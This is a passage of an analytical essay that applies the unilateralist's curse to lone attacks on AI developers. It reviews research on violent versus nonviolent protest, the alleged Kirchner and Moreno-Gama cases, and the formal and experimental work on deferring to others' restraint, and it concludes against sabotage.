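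The researchers' distinction also helps sort Alistair's list. They counted roadblocks and peaceful occupations as nonviolent, and anything intended to harm opponents or their property as violent. By that standard, a blockade of OpenAI's offices is nonviolent, like the pickets, while sabotage is violent, like assault, even if nobody gets hurt.

Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, in which nonviolent tactics strongly increased support compared with violent ones. People preferred nonviolence mainly because they thought it was morally right, and much less because they expected it to work. A saboteur who tries to win the public over by explaining that the attack was necessary therefore doesn't address most people's main objection, which is moral. Some persuasion may still be possible. In experiments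 by Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement’s Use of Violence*, people were more willing to support a movement's violence if they read that it had tried peaceful methods and failed.

What people tell researchers may differ from what they do, so evidence from real events is more useful. *Do Protests Work?* includes one natural experiment on violence, in which Omar Wasow applied the rainfall method to violent protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that they reduced their side's votes. *Do Protests Work?* rates the study's quality as medium, and rainfall studies can go wrong. In one study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, the weather in six out of nine comparison periods also seemed to predict the election result, which should not have happened if the protests were the cause.

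Other research suggests that violent protest can work. Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, presented protest scenarios to American citizens, members of civic organisations and public officials. Respondents disapproved of violent protests, but the violence also made a policy response more likely. Studies that measure only a tactic's popularity will miss this effect. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), in *Violence, What is It Good for?*, argue that repeated waves of riots can wear down a government's resources and its will to refuse. Their explanation depends on the riots accumulating, so it does not cover a single attack by one person. A lone attacker could hope to start a wave, but would then be relying on many other people to join in.

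Critics of the research that favours nonviolence also argue that a violent group that succeeds can frighten people into silence, or into blaming its opponents, and that experiments with news articles won't detect this. A commenter on nablatheta's essay adds that people stop using the word "terrorist" for those who win, so their successes drop out of the record of terrorism. The critics suspect publication bias too, because few academics would want to write or approve a paper showing that violence works.

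The charge of bias has some merit. Orazani and colleagues found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, so the true effect is probably smaller than 0.25. But Duckman and colleagues and Onursal and colleagues reported results in favour of violence, so such findings do get published. The point about intimidation is a sound criticism of laboratory studies. It has less force against Wasow's result, because a person who is afraid to criticise a movement aloud can still vote against it in secret. To intimidate a whole industry, a group also has to keep its threat credible for a long time, which someone who expects to be in prison after one attack cannot do.

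A lone attack on an AI company would probably do more harm than good, but the evidence for this is indirect. It mostly concerns crowds, and nobody has studied enough attacks on AI developers to measure their effects.

### What one person can damage

The premise that one person is enough holds for the attack itself, but not for the lasting halt to AI development that the attacker wants. That halt would need governments to agree on a rule, companies to obey it and rivals abroad to do the same. Any major country could prevent it by refusing. The benefit therefore depends on many decisions by other people. If three parties each had to respond as the attacker wished, and each independently had an even chance of doing so, the attack would help one time in eight.

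A backlash also depends on other people's decisions, but it takes far fewer of them, and the people making them don't have to agree. A single official, newspaper or frightened company can start one. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by one activist, said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and another campaign group, PauseAI, both condemned violence of any kind. The incident involved only a threat, but it still raised questions about the risks of building any activist movement around AI safety.

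The firebomb at Altman's home had similar effects on a larger scale. According to Zvi, someone at the White House treated public discussion of AI's dangers as incitement, another commentator demanded that people stop saying AI could end humanity, and at least one person called for an end to activism by non-experts. Nearly all the prominent people who fear extinction had condemned violence for years, but they were still criticized. They could not prevent the act or fully separate themselves from it afterwards.

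Calls for silence may not lead to silence, and it's too early to tell whether these incidents did lasting damage. But there is reason to expect this kind of reaction again. nablatheta argues that people punish violence to protect an arrangement that benefits nearly everyone, in which people settle disputes by argument and the strong can't just take what they want. Sympathisers turn away and victims become martyrs because people can see what would happen if every group with an urgent cause did the same. An attacker can't expect an exemption for having a better cause, since every attacker believes theirs is better. Damage to property can provoke the reaction too. According to the R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires*, even limited or symbolic damage lets the authorities shift attention from the grievance to the protesters' behaviour.

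This imbalance affects the estimates as well as the outcome. The benefits an attacker imagines depend on a chain of events that nobody can check in advance, so they are easy to overrate. The person with the highest estimate is likely to be the one who has been most hopeful about each event.

### If violence is wrong anyway

Most people don't need this model to reject an attack. Zvi writes that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He explains that nearly everyone already agrees it is wrong, which is why people who fear AI so often stress its uselessness, which is less obvious. Someone who believes that one may never attack people for a political end doesn't need to calculate V*, and the curse doesn't change what they should do.

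Many people, however, think violence is wrong except in extreme circumstances, and human extinction is about as extreme as circumstances get. The curse is useful to them because deciding that a case is an exception is itself an uncertain judgment. If a thousand people accept the same rule and each decides alone when to suspend it, the rule fails whenever the person most inclined to see an exception sees one. Someone can be right that exceptions exist and still have good reason to doubt that they have found one that nearly everyone else with the same values has missed.

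Some people who would never injure anyone are less sure that damaging a machine is wrong. The argument applies there too, because the curse depends only on whether V* is negative and people's estimates of it vary, not on the kind of harm. Bostrom and colleagues say their proposal doesn't rely on any particular moral theory. Someone who judges rules by their consequences could treat restraint in these situations as a moral duty in its own right, while others could treat it as a practical aid to doing what they already think is right.

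The curse should not replace the ordinary moral objection to sabotage. It gives a person reason to hold back because others disagree, so that reason weakens if the person comes to believe that others secretly agree. If most people capable of an attack favoured it, the curse would provide no objection, but the victims would have just as strong a claim not to be attacked.

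## Did the people accused of violence know that others disagreed?

People can learn from others' restraint only if they know that those others considered violence and rejected it. Two cases have enough of a public record to ask what the accused knew. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025 after he allegedly assaulted a colleague and gave up on nonviolence. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama over the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home.

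No court had ruled on the alleged violence as of the latest reports, from April 2026 for Kirchner and July 2026 for Moreno-Gama. Most of the evidence is therefore allegation, and much of it comes from groups with a strong interest in distancing themselves from both men.

### Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Kirchner had fallen out with more cautious allies before. In February 2024 he helped PauseAI US organise a lawful protest outside OpenAI, according to the group's statement in the forum discussion *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development and rejects all lawbreaking. Its director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that she "kicked them out" when Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, pushed for civil disobedience. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Its members were willing to be arrested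 for blocking doors, but the group committed itself to nonviolence.

Two of Stop AI's organisers, Matthew Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, described Kirchner's break with the group to a reporter. At a planning meeting in mid-November 2025, Kirchner argued with the others about the wording of a message for a demonstration, and left saying he would go ahead with his own idea. Hall, the group's newly elected leader, said Kirchner demanded access to its funds that evening and punched him several times when Hall refused. The next morning, by Hall's account, Kirchner apologised, but said the movement was too slow and that he no longer thought nonviolence was working. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went to the hospital with Hall. The reporter could not reach Kirchner for comment.

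Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and some members called the police. When he missed a court hearing over an earlier protest arrest, they went to his home and found it empty. They then warned the police again and alerted several AI companies, and at least one other campaigner phoned the companies' security teams. On November 21 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to murder people there, but Wilkins wrote at the time, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, that it was unclear whether Kirchner had made the threats. He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

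If Hall's account is accurate, Kirchner knew that his colleagues disagreed with him. They also feared that AI would kill everyone, and some had broken the law to oppose it, so he could not easily dismiss their objection as complacency. The reason he reportedly gave, slow progress, doesn't answer their objection. It is evidence about what peaceful protest achieves, but it doesn't show that violence would achieve more.

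His earlier dispute with Elmore may have made it easier for him to dismiss their disagreement. He had already rejected one group's limits as too timid and founded another group with looser limits. Someone with that history could see the next refusal as more timidity, even from people who had sided with him the first time.

Still, the case is a poor example of the curse. The alleged assault grew out of a quarrel about money, not an attempt to slow AI development. Nobody has reported an attack by Kirchner on an AI company. He may never have intended one, or the warnings may have deterred him. He may also have considered one and decided against it, in which case his restraint would count, under the curse argument, as evidence against acting.

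### What Daniel Moreno-Gama asked, and what he allegedly wrote

Moreno-Gama had some contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, roughly one every three weeks. PauseAI told Lozano and Oyekanmi (*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026) that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", without specifying how. Elmore says that he never had an official role and that PauseAI has always clearly prohibited violence.

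Stop AI says that he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to the group, someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there.

If this is accurate, he knew that Stop AI did not tolerate talk of violence. But he had asked what the forum allowed, not whether violence would help. A group might ban such talk to protect itself legally, whatever its members privately believed, so he learned less from the answer than he would have from an argument. He could have asked people why they opposed violence, but there is no sign that he did. The many condemnations after the attack, including one by the Future of Life Institute, are not evidence of what he knew beforehand.

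According to the federal complaint, police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and made threats against Altman. Lozano and Oyekanmi report that in it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". Nobody was hurt, but the U.S. Attorney's Office also alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman.

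He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder on May 5, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI.

If the quoted words about leading by example are his, he knew that people who shared his fears were holding back, since nobody needs to lead by example if others are already doing the same thing, and he saw their restraint as a problem to overcome. By the reasoning of the unilateralist's curse, their restraint should have made him doubt his own judgment. If his lawyer is right about his earlier advocacy, he had once favoured peaceful methods himself.

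Moreno-Gama may not have acted entirely alone. In June 2026 the police were looking for a woman who might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). It is not established that she helped him or that she knew what the help was for. If both are true, he had found at least one person who agreed with him, which might have reassured him more than it should have.

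### Honest error, distress or a wish to prove sincerity

Bostrom and colleagues model a well-meaning, reasonably competent person who happens to overestimate an act's value. This description probably fits neither man.

Moreno-Gama's lawyers have offered a different explanation from the start. Courthouse News reports that at a detention hearing, Ward said Moreno-Gama had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026 and had more than one diagnosis, while the prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. By July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward was saying Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the alleged attack. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets a judge pause a case while the defendant gets treatment, but the defence was not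 pursuing it for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the authorities called the attack planned and "not spontaneous". This doesn't rule out the defence's account, because a person can plan carefully while acting on a delusion. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes the suspect's messages as growing more urgent in the months before the attack, and he was seeking treatment during some of those months. His fear of AI may have worsened his illness, or his illness may have intensified the fear, but public information doesn't show which.

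Kirchner's friends also said he could be dogmatic and hot-headed and often worried that AI would kill his sister. A commentary in City Journal goes further and presents him as a disaffected young man whose fixation on violence found a moral rationale in the anti-AI movement. He has not given his own account, so this is a guess about his character, and the people who knew him said they had believed he was committed to nonviolence.

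The model can partly account for distress by giving some people larger errors. Take a hundred people and an act with V* = −3. If they all judge equally well, the chance that somebody acts is 13 percent. Now suppose one of them is in a crisis that triples the size of their errors. That person alone has a 16 percent chance of acting, more than the other 99 combined. Even if the other 99 became so careful that they never acted, about 60 percent of the group's risk would remain.

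A small number of people in crisis could account for much of the danger, and they are the least likely to be helped by an argument about estimates. Someone in acute psychosis can't be expected to work out what other people's restraint implies. Other people have to notice and intervene, as Stop AI's members did when they warned the police and the companies about their co-founder.

A wish to prove sincerity is harder to fit into the model. A great personal sacrifice can show that someone means what they say, but not that they are right. In the model, everyone is already sincere, including those who decline to act, so proof of sincerity gives nobody a reason to raise their estimate of V*. Someone who acts partly to demonstrate something about themselves may also find the act worthwhile even if they doubt that it will slow AI at all.

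The alleged passage resembles the taunt that people who really feared extinction would already be violent, because both treat violence as the test of belief. There's no evidence that Moreno-Gama had seen such taunts, but they could do harm if someone in his position took them seriously.

The description of an isolated actor fits him better than Kirchner. He sent one message every three weeks, which gave others little chance to argue with him, and he left Stop AI's forum as soon as he learned the rule. Kirchner worked closely with people who opposed violence, and his ties with them ended only after the alleged assault.

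Some critics blame the movement's message instead. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even without any call for violence. This plausibly explains why a distressed person might choose an AI company as a target. It's a much weaker explanation of why these two men, out of everyone who heard the same message, reportedly turned towards violence. Lubrano, whom Goldman also interviewed, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns could breed resentment.

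Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* that preventing radicalisation requires active effort. The exchange on Stop AI's forum supports him. The ban on talk of violence protected the group, but it also ended the conversation before anyone explained to the newcomer why violence was a bad idea.

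### Why these cases can't supply the model's numbers

The known cases leave out nearly everyone who gave up on violence after learning that others disagreed, because people who consider violence and decide against it rarely announce the fact. If a hundred people came close to an attack, learned that their allies opposed it, and 99 of them gave up the idea, the public would hear only about the one who went ahead. These cases therefore don't show that knowing about disagreement fails to stop people.

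For the same reason, nobody can work out N, the number of people who consider an attack, or p, the chance that any one of them carries it out. Ten people who each have a one in ten chance of acting would carry out one attack on average, and so would 10,000 people who each have a one in 10,000 chance. The probability of at least one attack is 65 percent for the small group and 63 percent for the large one.

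If everyone acts naively and errors follow a bell curve, a one in ten chance of acting corresponds to an act with V* of about −1.3, and a one in 10,000 chance to an act with V* of about −3.7. We therefore can't tell from one attack whether many people are tempted or only a few, or whether their judgment is generally good. Two or three attacks would hardly help, because the calculation assumes that people have equal and independent chances of acting, which isn't true of people whose errors come from illness or a shared source.

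Adding cases with unknown motives would make the count larger but no more informative. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the shooting, the police had given no details of a suspect or motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had also counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers in a year. Someone who shot at a councillor's home over a power bill would not have been trying to save humanity from extinction, and counting the Indianapolis shooting alongside the attack on Altman's home would double the apparent number of attacks with that motive.

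## Can a careful person correct for the curse alone?

Someone who accepts that other people's restraint is evidence still has to decide how far to lower their own estimate. Bidders who know about the winner's curse face much the same problem, and they solve it without consulting their rivals by bidding less than they think the item is worth, which economists call *bid shading*. Bostrom and colleagues describe an equivalent for unilateralist situations, which they call the *meta-rationality model* because people who use it reason about how reliable their own reasoning is.

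### Supposing that everyone else has refused

One person's choice settles the outcome only in the *decisive case*, in which nobody else acts. In that case, everyone else who considered the initiative has turned it down, so the person should estimate its value as if they knew this, even if they don't know what anyone else thinks.

The person considers each value that V*, the initiative's true value, might have and estimates how likely the others would be to all hold back if that value were correct. Many refusals are much less likely if the initiative is very good than if it is bad, so high values lose most of their weight and the weighted average falls. The person acts only if that average is still above zero.

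Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Before anyone looks at the evidence, V* follows a bell curve centered on zero with a variance of 1. Each person's estimate has an error with the same variance. If only one person can act, that person should do so on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. The same calculation for a hundred people gives a threshold of about 2.5.

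Suppose one of two people has an estimate of exactly 0.54. On that evidence alone, their best guess at V* is 0.27, half the estimate, because large estimates tend to contain large errors. If the other person follows the same rule and has held back, the best guess drops to zero. With any lower estimate, acting in the decisive case would do harm on average.

If four people all correct for the curse by waiting for an estimate above 1, the chance that at least one of them carries out an act with V* = −1 falls from about 50 percent to about 9 percent. But they also miss a good act with V* = +1 about 6 percent of the time, which naive agents almost never do.

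These thresholds assume that the initiative was as likely to help as to harm before anyone examined it. That assumption is more favorable to sabotage than the evidence on what attacks achieve supports. If a kind of initiative had an average value of −1 and nothing else changed, even the only person able to act would need an estimate above +1 to justify acting.

### What the person would have to know

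To calculate the threshold exactly, a person needs to know how good or bad such initiatives usually are, how large people's errors tend to be, whether the errors are independent and how many other people could act. They also need to know that the others are following the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the full calculation may typically be infeasible, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of a real act can seldom be expressed as a single number.

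Someone who doesn't know how many others are considering an attack may still be able to make a rough correction. The threshold rises only from 1 to 2.5 when the number of people goes from four to a hundred, so a person who miscounts the others still does much better than one who ignores them.

People may find it harder to notice that they have misjudged the size of their own errors. If both people's errors were twice as large, the threshold for two people would nearly double, from 0.54 to about 1.04. The people who most need the correction, those who are too sure of their judgment, will therefore set the threshold too low.

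In theory, people could avoid all this by comparing estimates. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who all know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. But real people start from different assumptions, and someone planning a crime can hardly share their estimate with others. They could still reason from the decisive case, which requires no communication.

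### Why "never act" doesn't follow

The requirement that everyone follows the same strategy leads to a puzzle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works through it using a model of juries from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Any one of N people can carry out an initiative that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal about which it is, and the signal is right with probability r. They all want the same outcome, and carrying out a bad initiative is as bad as failing to carry out a good one.

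Suppose that everyone acts whenever their signal is favourable, as naive agents would, and that one person does get a favourable signal. In the decisive case, the other N − 1 people must all have had unfavourable ones. The single favourable signal cancels one of these and leaves N − 2, each of which multiplies the odds against the initiative by r/(1 − r). The chance that the initiative is good is therefore

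1 / (1 + (r/(1 − r))^(N − 2)).

If fifteen people each receive a signal that is right 75 percent of the time, thirteen unfavourable signals are left over, and each one triples the odds against the initiative being good. The chance that it is good is about one in 1.6 million.

Nobody who understood this would act on a favourable signal, because each person would improve the expected outcome by ignoring theirs. Acting on every favourable signal is therefore not a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no one can do better by changing only their own.

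If all fifteen people conclude that a rational person should never act, as seems to follow, they all hold back whatever their signals were, so their restraint is no evidence about the initiative. A person with a favourable signal then has only that signal to go on. It is right 75 percent of the time, so they should act. But everyone else with a favourable signal can reason the same way, and if they would all act, the argument for holding back applies again.

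The circle stops if people act on a favourable signal only some of the time. Let s be the probability that they do. Another person then holds back with probability 1 − rs if the initiative is good and 1 − (1 − r)s if it is bad. Restraint is now mild evidence against the initiative, and it grows stronger as s rises. At the equilibrium, the restraint of all the others exactly balances one favourable signal:

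(r/(1 − r)) × [(1 − rs) / (1 − (1 − r)s)]^(N − 1) = 1.

For fifteen people and 75 percent accuracy, s is about 15 percent. In larger groups it is lower.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, signals vary in strength, so people can use a threshold instead of deciding at random, which nobody planning an attack would do. Most people who lean towards acting hold back, and only those with unusually strong evidence go ahead.

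Armstrong (2012) proved two results about such groups in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*. If identical people cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is also a Nash equilibrium, so no individual can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone. And if that strategy leaves some decisions to chance, any one person can change how they make those decisions without altering the expected outcome. One of the fifteen could therefore refuse every time without making the expected outcome worse. Even after a favourable signal, acting is only as good as refusing.

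### How much the reasoning helps

The table compares ways in which the same fifteen people could decide, again with signals that are right 75 percent of the time.

| How the group decides | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any favourable signal | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each acts on a favourable signal about 15% of the time (the equilibrium) | 42.6% | 17.7% |
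| One person, chosen beforehand, decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the risk of a harmful act. The risk at equilibrium levels off at about 42 percent as more people join, instead of approaching 100 percent. If each person's signal were right 90 percent of the time, the risk would level off at about 24 percent.

Even so, if good and harmful initiatives are equally common, fifteen careful people who can't communicate make the wrong choice 30 percent of the time, while any one of them deciding for the whole group would be wrong only 25 percent of the time. Armstrong anticipated this, noting that giving people different roles could well beat the best strategy they all share. A majority vote does far better than either fifteen separate decisions or a single decider, because it uses all fifteen signals.

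### Does the threat of extinction justify taking the chance?

The argument so far has treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could object that missing a chance to prevent extinction is incomparably worse than carrying out a useless attack, so even a slim chance of success would justify attacking.

The model has room for this objection. Let G be the gain from a good act and L the loss from a harmful one. A person should then want the act if their confidence that it is good exceeds

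c = L / (L + G).

The value of c is 0.5 when the gain and the loss are equal, and 0.1 when the gain is nine times as large as the loss. At the equilibrium for c = 0.1, each of the fifteen people acts on a favourable signal about 38 percent of the time. The group carries out a harmful act in about 78 percent of cases, up from 43 percent, and misses a good one in fewer than 1 percent. Given its values, the group isn't mistaken to accept many harmful acts in order to miss very few good ones.

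Larger gains weaken the case for restraint further. Once G is more than about 1.6 million times L, each of the fifteen should act on any favourable signal, just as a naive agent would. For a person who thinks a successful attack would save eight billion lives, and who counts only its direct victims as a loss, the ratio is above that threshold as long as the attack kills fewer than about 5,000 people. So if the direct victims were the only loss, the objection would succeed against this form of the argument.

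But an attack could also make extinction more likely, for instance by frightening companies into moving faster. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that this matters even to someone who has almost given up hope. If the chance of extinction is already 98 percent, a rise to 99 percent would halve humanity's chance of survival. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The post adds that violence might raise the chance of outcomes worse than extinction, involving vast suffering.

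All of these losses belong in L. If a harmful attack would raise the risk of extinction by as much as a good one would lower it, L and G are equal again and c returns to 0.5. The harm to the victims then raises c slightly. If the possible rise in risk is only a third of the possible fall, c is about 0.25, and the fifteen people carry out a harmful act about 65 percent of the time.

One commenter on the post argued that a violent faction would probably set itself apart from mainstream campaigners, as radical environmental groups have done without much effect on the wider climate movement. If so, the political damage would be smaller. But the reaction to the attack on Altman's home suggests that critics may not distinguish between the two so clearly. The danger that frightened companies would speed up doesn't depend on the campaigners' reputation.

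Being more afraid of AI doesn't lower c by itself, because the value someone places on humanity's survival multiplies both L and G. To lower c, a person needs a reason to think that an attack that went well would reduce the risk by much more than one that went badly would increase it. There is little evidence about either amount, so a hopeful person can easily choose figures that favour acting.

### Do people reason this way?

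Juries offer a way to test whether people think about the decisive case. If a conviction needs every juror's vote, any one juror can block it, so this is a case of spoiling. A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict, and in that case their votes are evidence of guilt. A strategic juror may therefore vote to convict despite private doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that if all jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can lead to more convictions of innocent people, and that the danger may grow with the size of the jury.

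Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put groups of three or six people in an equivalent situation. Under the unanimity rule, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. So at least some people can work out, or sense, what it means to cast the deciding vote. But the groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of what the theory predicted. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for the mismatch with the theory by allowing for random errors in people's choices.

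Other experiments broadly agree. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and found that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that people still vote strategically when they aren't told r, the accuracy of their information, which is closer to real life.

These puzzles depend heavily on people deciding without talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the jury model to allow for communication and mistrials. It identifies conditions under which jurors can vote as they see the evidence, and a unanimity rule then makes fewer errors than any other voting rule.

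Evidence from auctions is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which companies bidding in federal auctions were impressively rational. Laboratory participants do worse. In a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, reanalysed in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), people bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. The company was worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the seller, but the seller accepted only bids above its own valuation, so acceptance was a sign of lower value. In one version, the best bid was 3.00 and a buyer who ignored that sign entirely would have bid 3.56, but participants bid even more.

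In another version, people bid too little. The best bid was 1.00, and a buyer who ignored what acceptance implied would have bid 0.81, but people bid even less. Recklessness alone doesn't explain this. People failed to ask what they would learn if their bid succeeded, which led them to bid too much in one version and too little in the other. A person who pictures a successful attack without asking why nobody else has tried it is making a similar mistake.

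In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, along with three supplementary studies. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play games for money. In each case, one person could impose an event on the whole group, whose members had the same goal but different information.

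People often imposed an event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also feared being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes led them to pass up an event that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often, as the curse predicts. Fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

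In one of these games, which Baldava describes in the computer simulation *Unilateralist*, one of two boxes contains a prize, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes and has a stated chance of being right, between 51 and 100 percent. Baldava estimates from the experimental data that people in a group of three insist on box B when they are about 76 percent sure it holds the prize, which is close to the ideal of 75. In a group of forty, the ideal rises to about 96 percent, but people's threshold rises only to about 77. A prize of a dollar instead of a cent raises their threshold by about four points, although the stakes shouldn't affect it in this game.

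If real people behave like this, they correct reasonably well when there are one or two others in the group, but hardly at all when there are many. Individual thresholds also vary, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points in the simulation, so a large group is likely to include someone who acts on very weak evidence.

One careful person can do little to prevent a harmful act if everyone else is naive. If fourteen of the fifteen people in the earlier example are naive and the last never acts, a harmful act goes ahead 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent if all are naive. But the careful person's own decision becomes easier. The argument against "never act" depended on everyone else reasoning just as carefully, which would make their restraint uninformative. Naive people hold back only when their own evidence is unfavourable. If all fourteen have held back, the chance that the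 act is good is one in 1.6 million, and the careful person should refuse however favourable their own evidence is.

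## Whose judgment should the person defer to?

Even careful people carry out too many harmful acts when they decide separately, so private reasoning offers only limited protection. Under the principle of conformity, people acting for the common good become sufficiently less likely to undertake or spoil an initiative alone to lift the curse. Bostrom and colleagues say that a policy *lifts* the curse if, when everyone follows it, the group could expect to carry out neither too many initiatives nor too few.

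The principle sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. A person can lower their own estimate by reasoning from the decisive case, as the last section described. They can also discuss the decision with others, or let others make it.

### Talking it over

In the *collective deliberation model*, people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, hoping to resolve their disagreement. In theory, this greatly reduces the risk of a harmful act. If five naive people separately judge an act with V* = −1, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them carries it out. If they pool their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, many of their errors cancel out and the chance falls to 1.3 percent.

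Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people will often be able to reach agreement through discussion. Discussion takes time, and people may not know who else is considering the same act. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step, as with the airborne virus. People who have heard all the same facts can still disagree.

Discussing a planned crime is also risky. In many countries, agreeing with someone to commit a crime is an offence even if nobody carries it out, and a listener may call the police, as Stop AI's members did about their co-founder. Someone with a definite plan therefore has reason to tell nobody, or only people they expect to agree. Telling only sympathisers may be worse than telling nobody, because it feels like getting a second opinion but provides very little new evidence.

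People have argued in public for years about the more general question of whether violence would help, and anyone can read those arguments without revealing a plan. But reading them doesn't give anyone else a chance to hear the reader's own reasoning and point out where it goes wrong. Talking honestly to a friend or a doctor about the fear behind the plan might provide some of that feedback.

### Complying without agreeing

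Under the *moral deference model*, a person can go on believing that an attack would save the world, as long as they follow a shared rule on whether to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The model suits people who are very sure of themselves, because they are the least likely to lower their own estimates by enough.

Even a rule unrelated to good judgment can work. Suppose everyone accepts that only the tallest person able to act may do so, and only if that person thinks the act worthwhile. With V* = −1, the chance that a group of five carries out the harmful act drops from 58 percent to 16 percent, and it stays at 16 percent however large the group becomes. With V* = +1, the group misses the good act in 16 percent of cases. The two mistakes are equally likely, so the bias towards acting is gone. The rule works because a single estimate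 decides, and that estimate isn't chosen for being the highest.

Letting only the tallest person decide has obvious faults, since that person may be a poor judge and hardly anyone would agree to the rule. It is still instructive for someone considering sabotage. If a thousand people could act, the rule would require 999 of them to refuse whatever they believe, and a person who knows nothing about the others should assume that they are one of the 999.

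### What the law already settles

A more practical norm is to defer to existing laws and customs, as long as the curse would lift if everyone did so. The customs can be informal. In the early 2000s, some people feared that two published studies could help people develop biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse and to ask outsiders for advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to lift the curse.

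The norm immediately rules out sabotage, because arson, assault and destroying other people's property are crimes practically everywhere. To apply it, the person doesn't have to find out who else is considering an attack, guess how large anyone's errors are or trust anyone with a secret.

Many legal systems allow some exceptions to their prohibitions through a defence of necessity, for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Without exceptions, a prohibition could correct too much, because it would stop beneficial attacks as well as harmful ones, and the principle of conformity aims at neither too many initiatives nor too few. The important point for the curse is that a court, rather than the person who wants the exception, decides whether the defence applies. Courts usually ask whether the danger was immediate and whether any lawful alternative existed, and it would be hard to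 defend an attack meant to prevent the building of some future AI system on either ground.

Bostrom and colleagues admit two weaknesses in this norm. First, laws differ between countries, so if each country follows its own, the country most favourable to an initiative will probably allow it. This is a serious problem for geoengineering but a small one for sabotage, which countries agree in prohibiting. Second, following the norm can mean deferring to biased institutions, and a common complaint is that governments are biased about AI.

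### Votes, held and imagined

Where no suitable law exists, people can create a new procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Any laboratory could have carried on alone, but the moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

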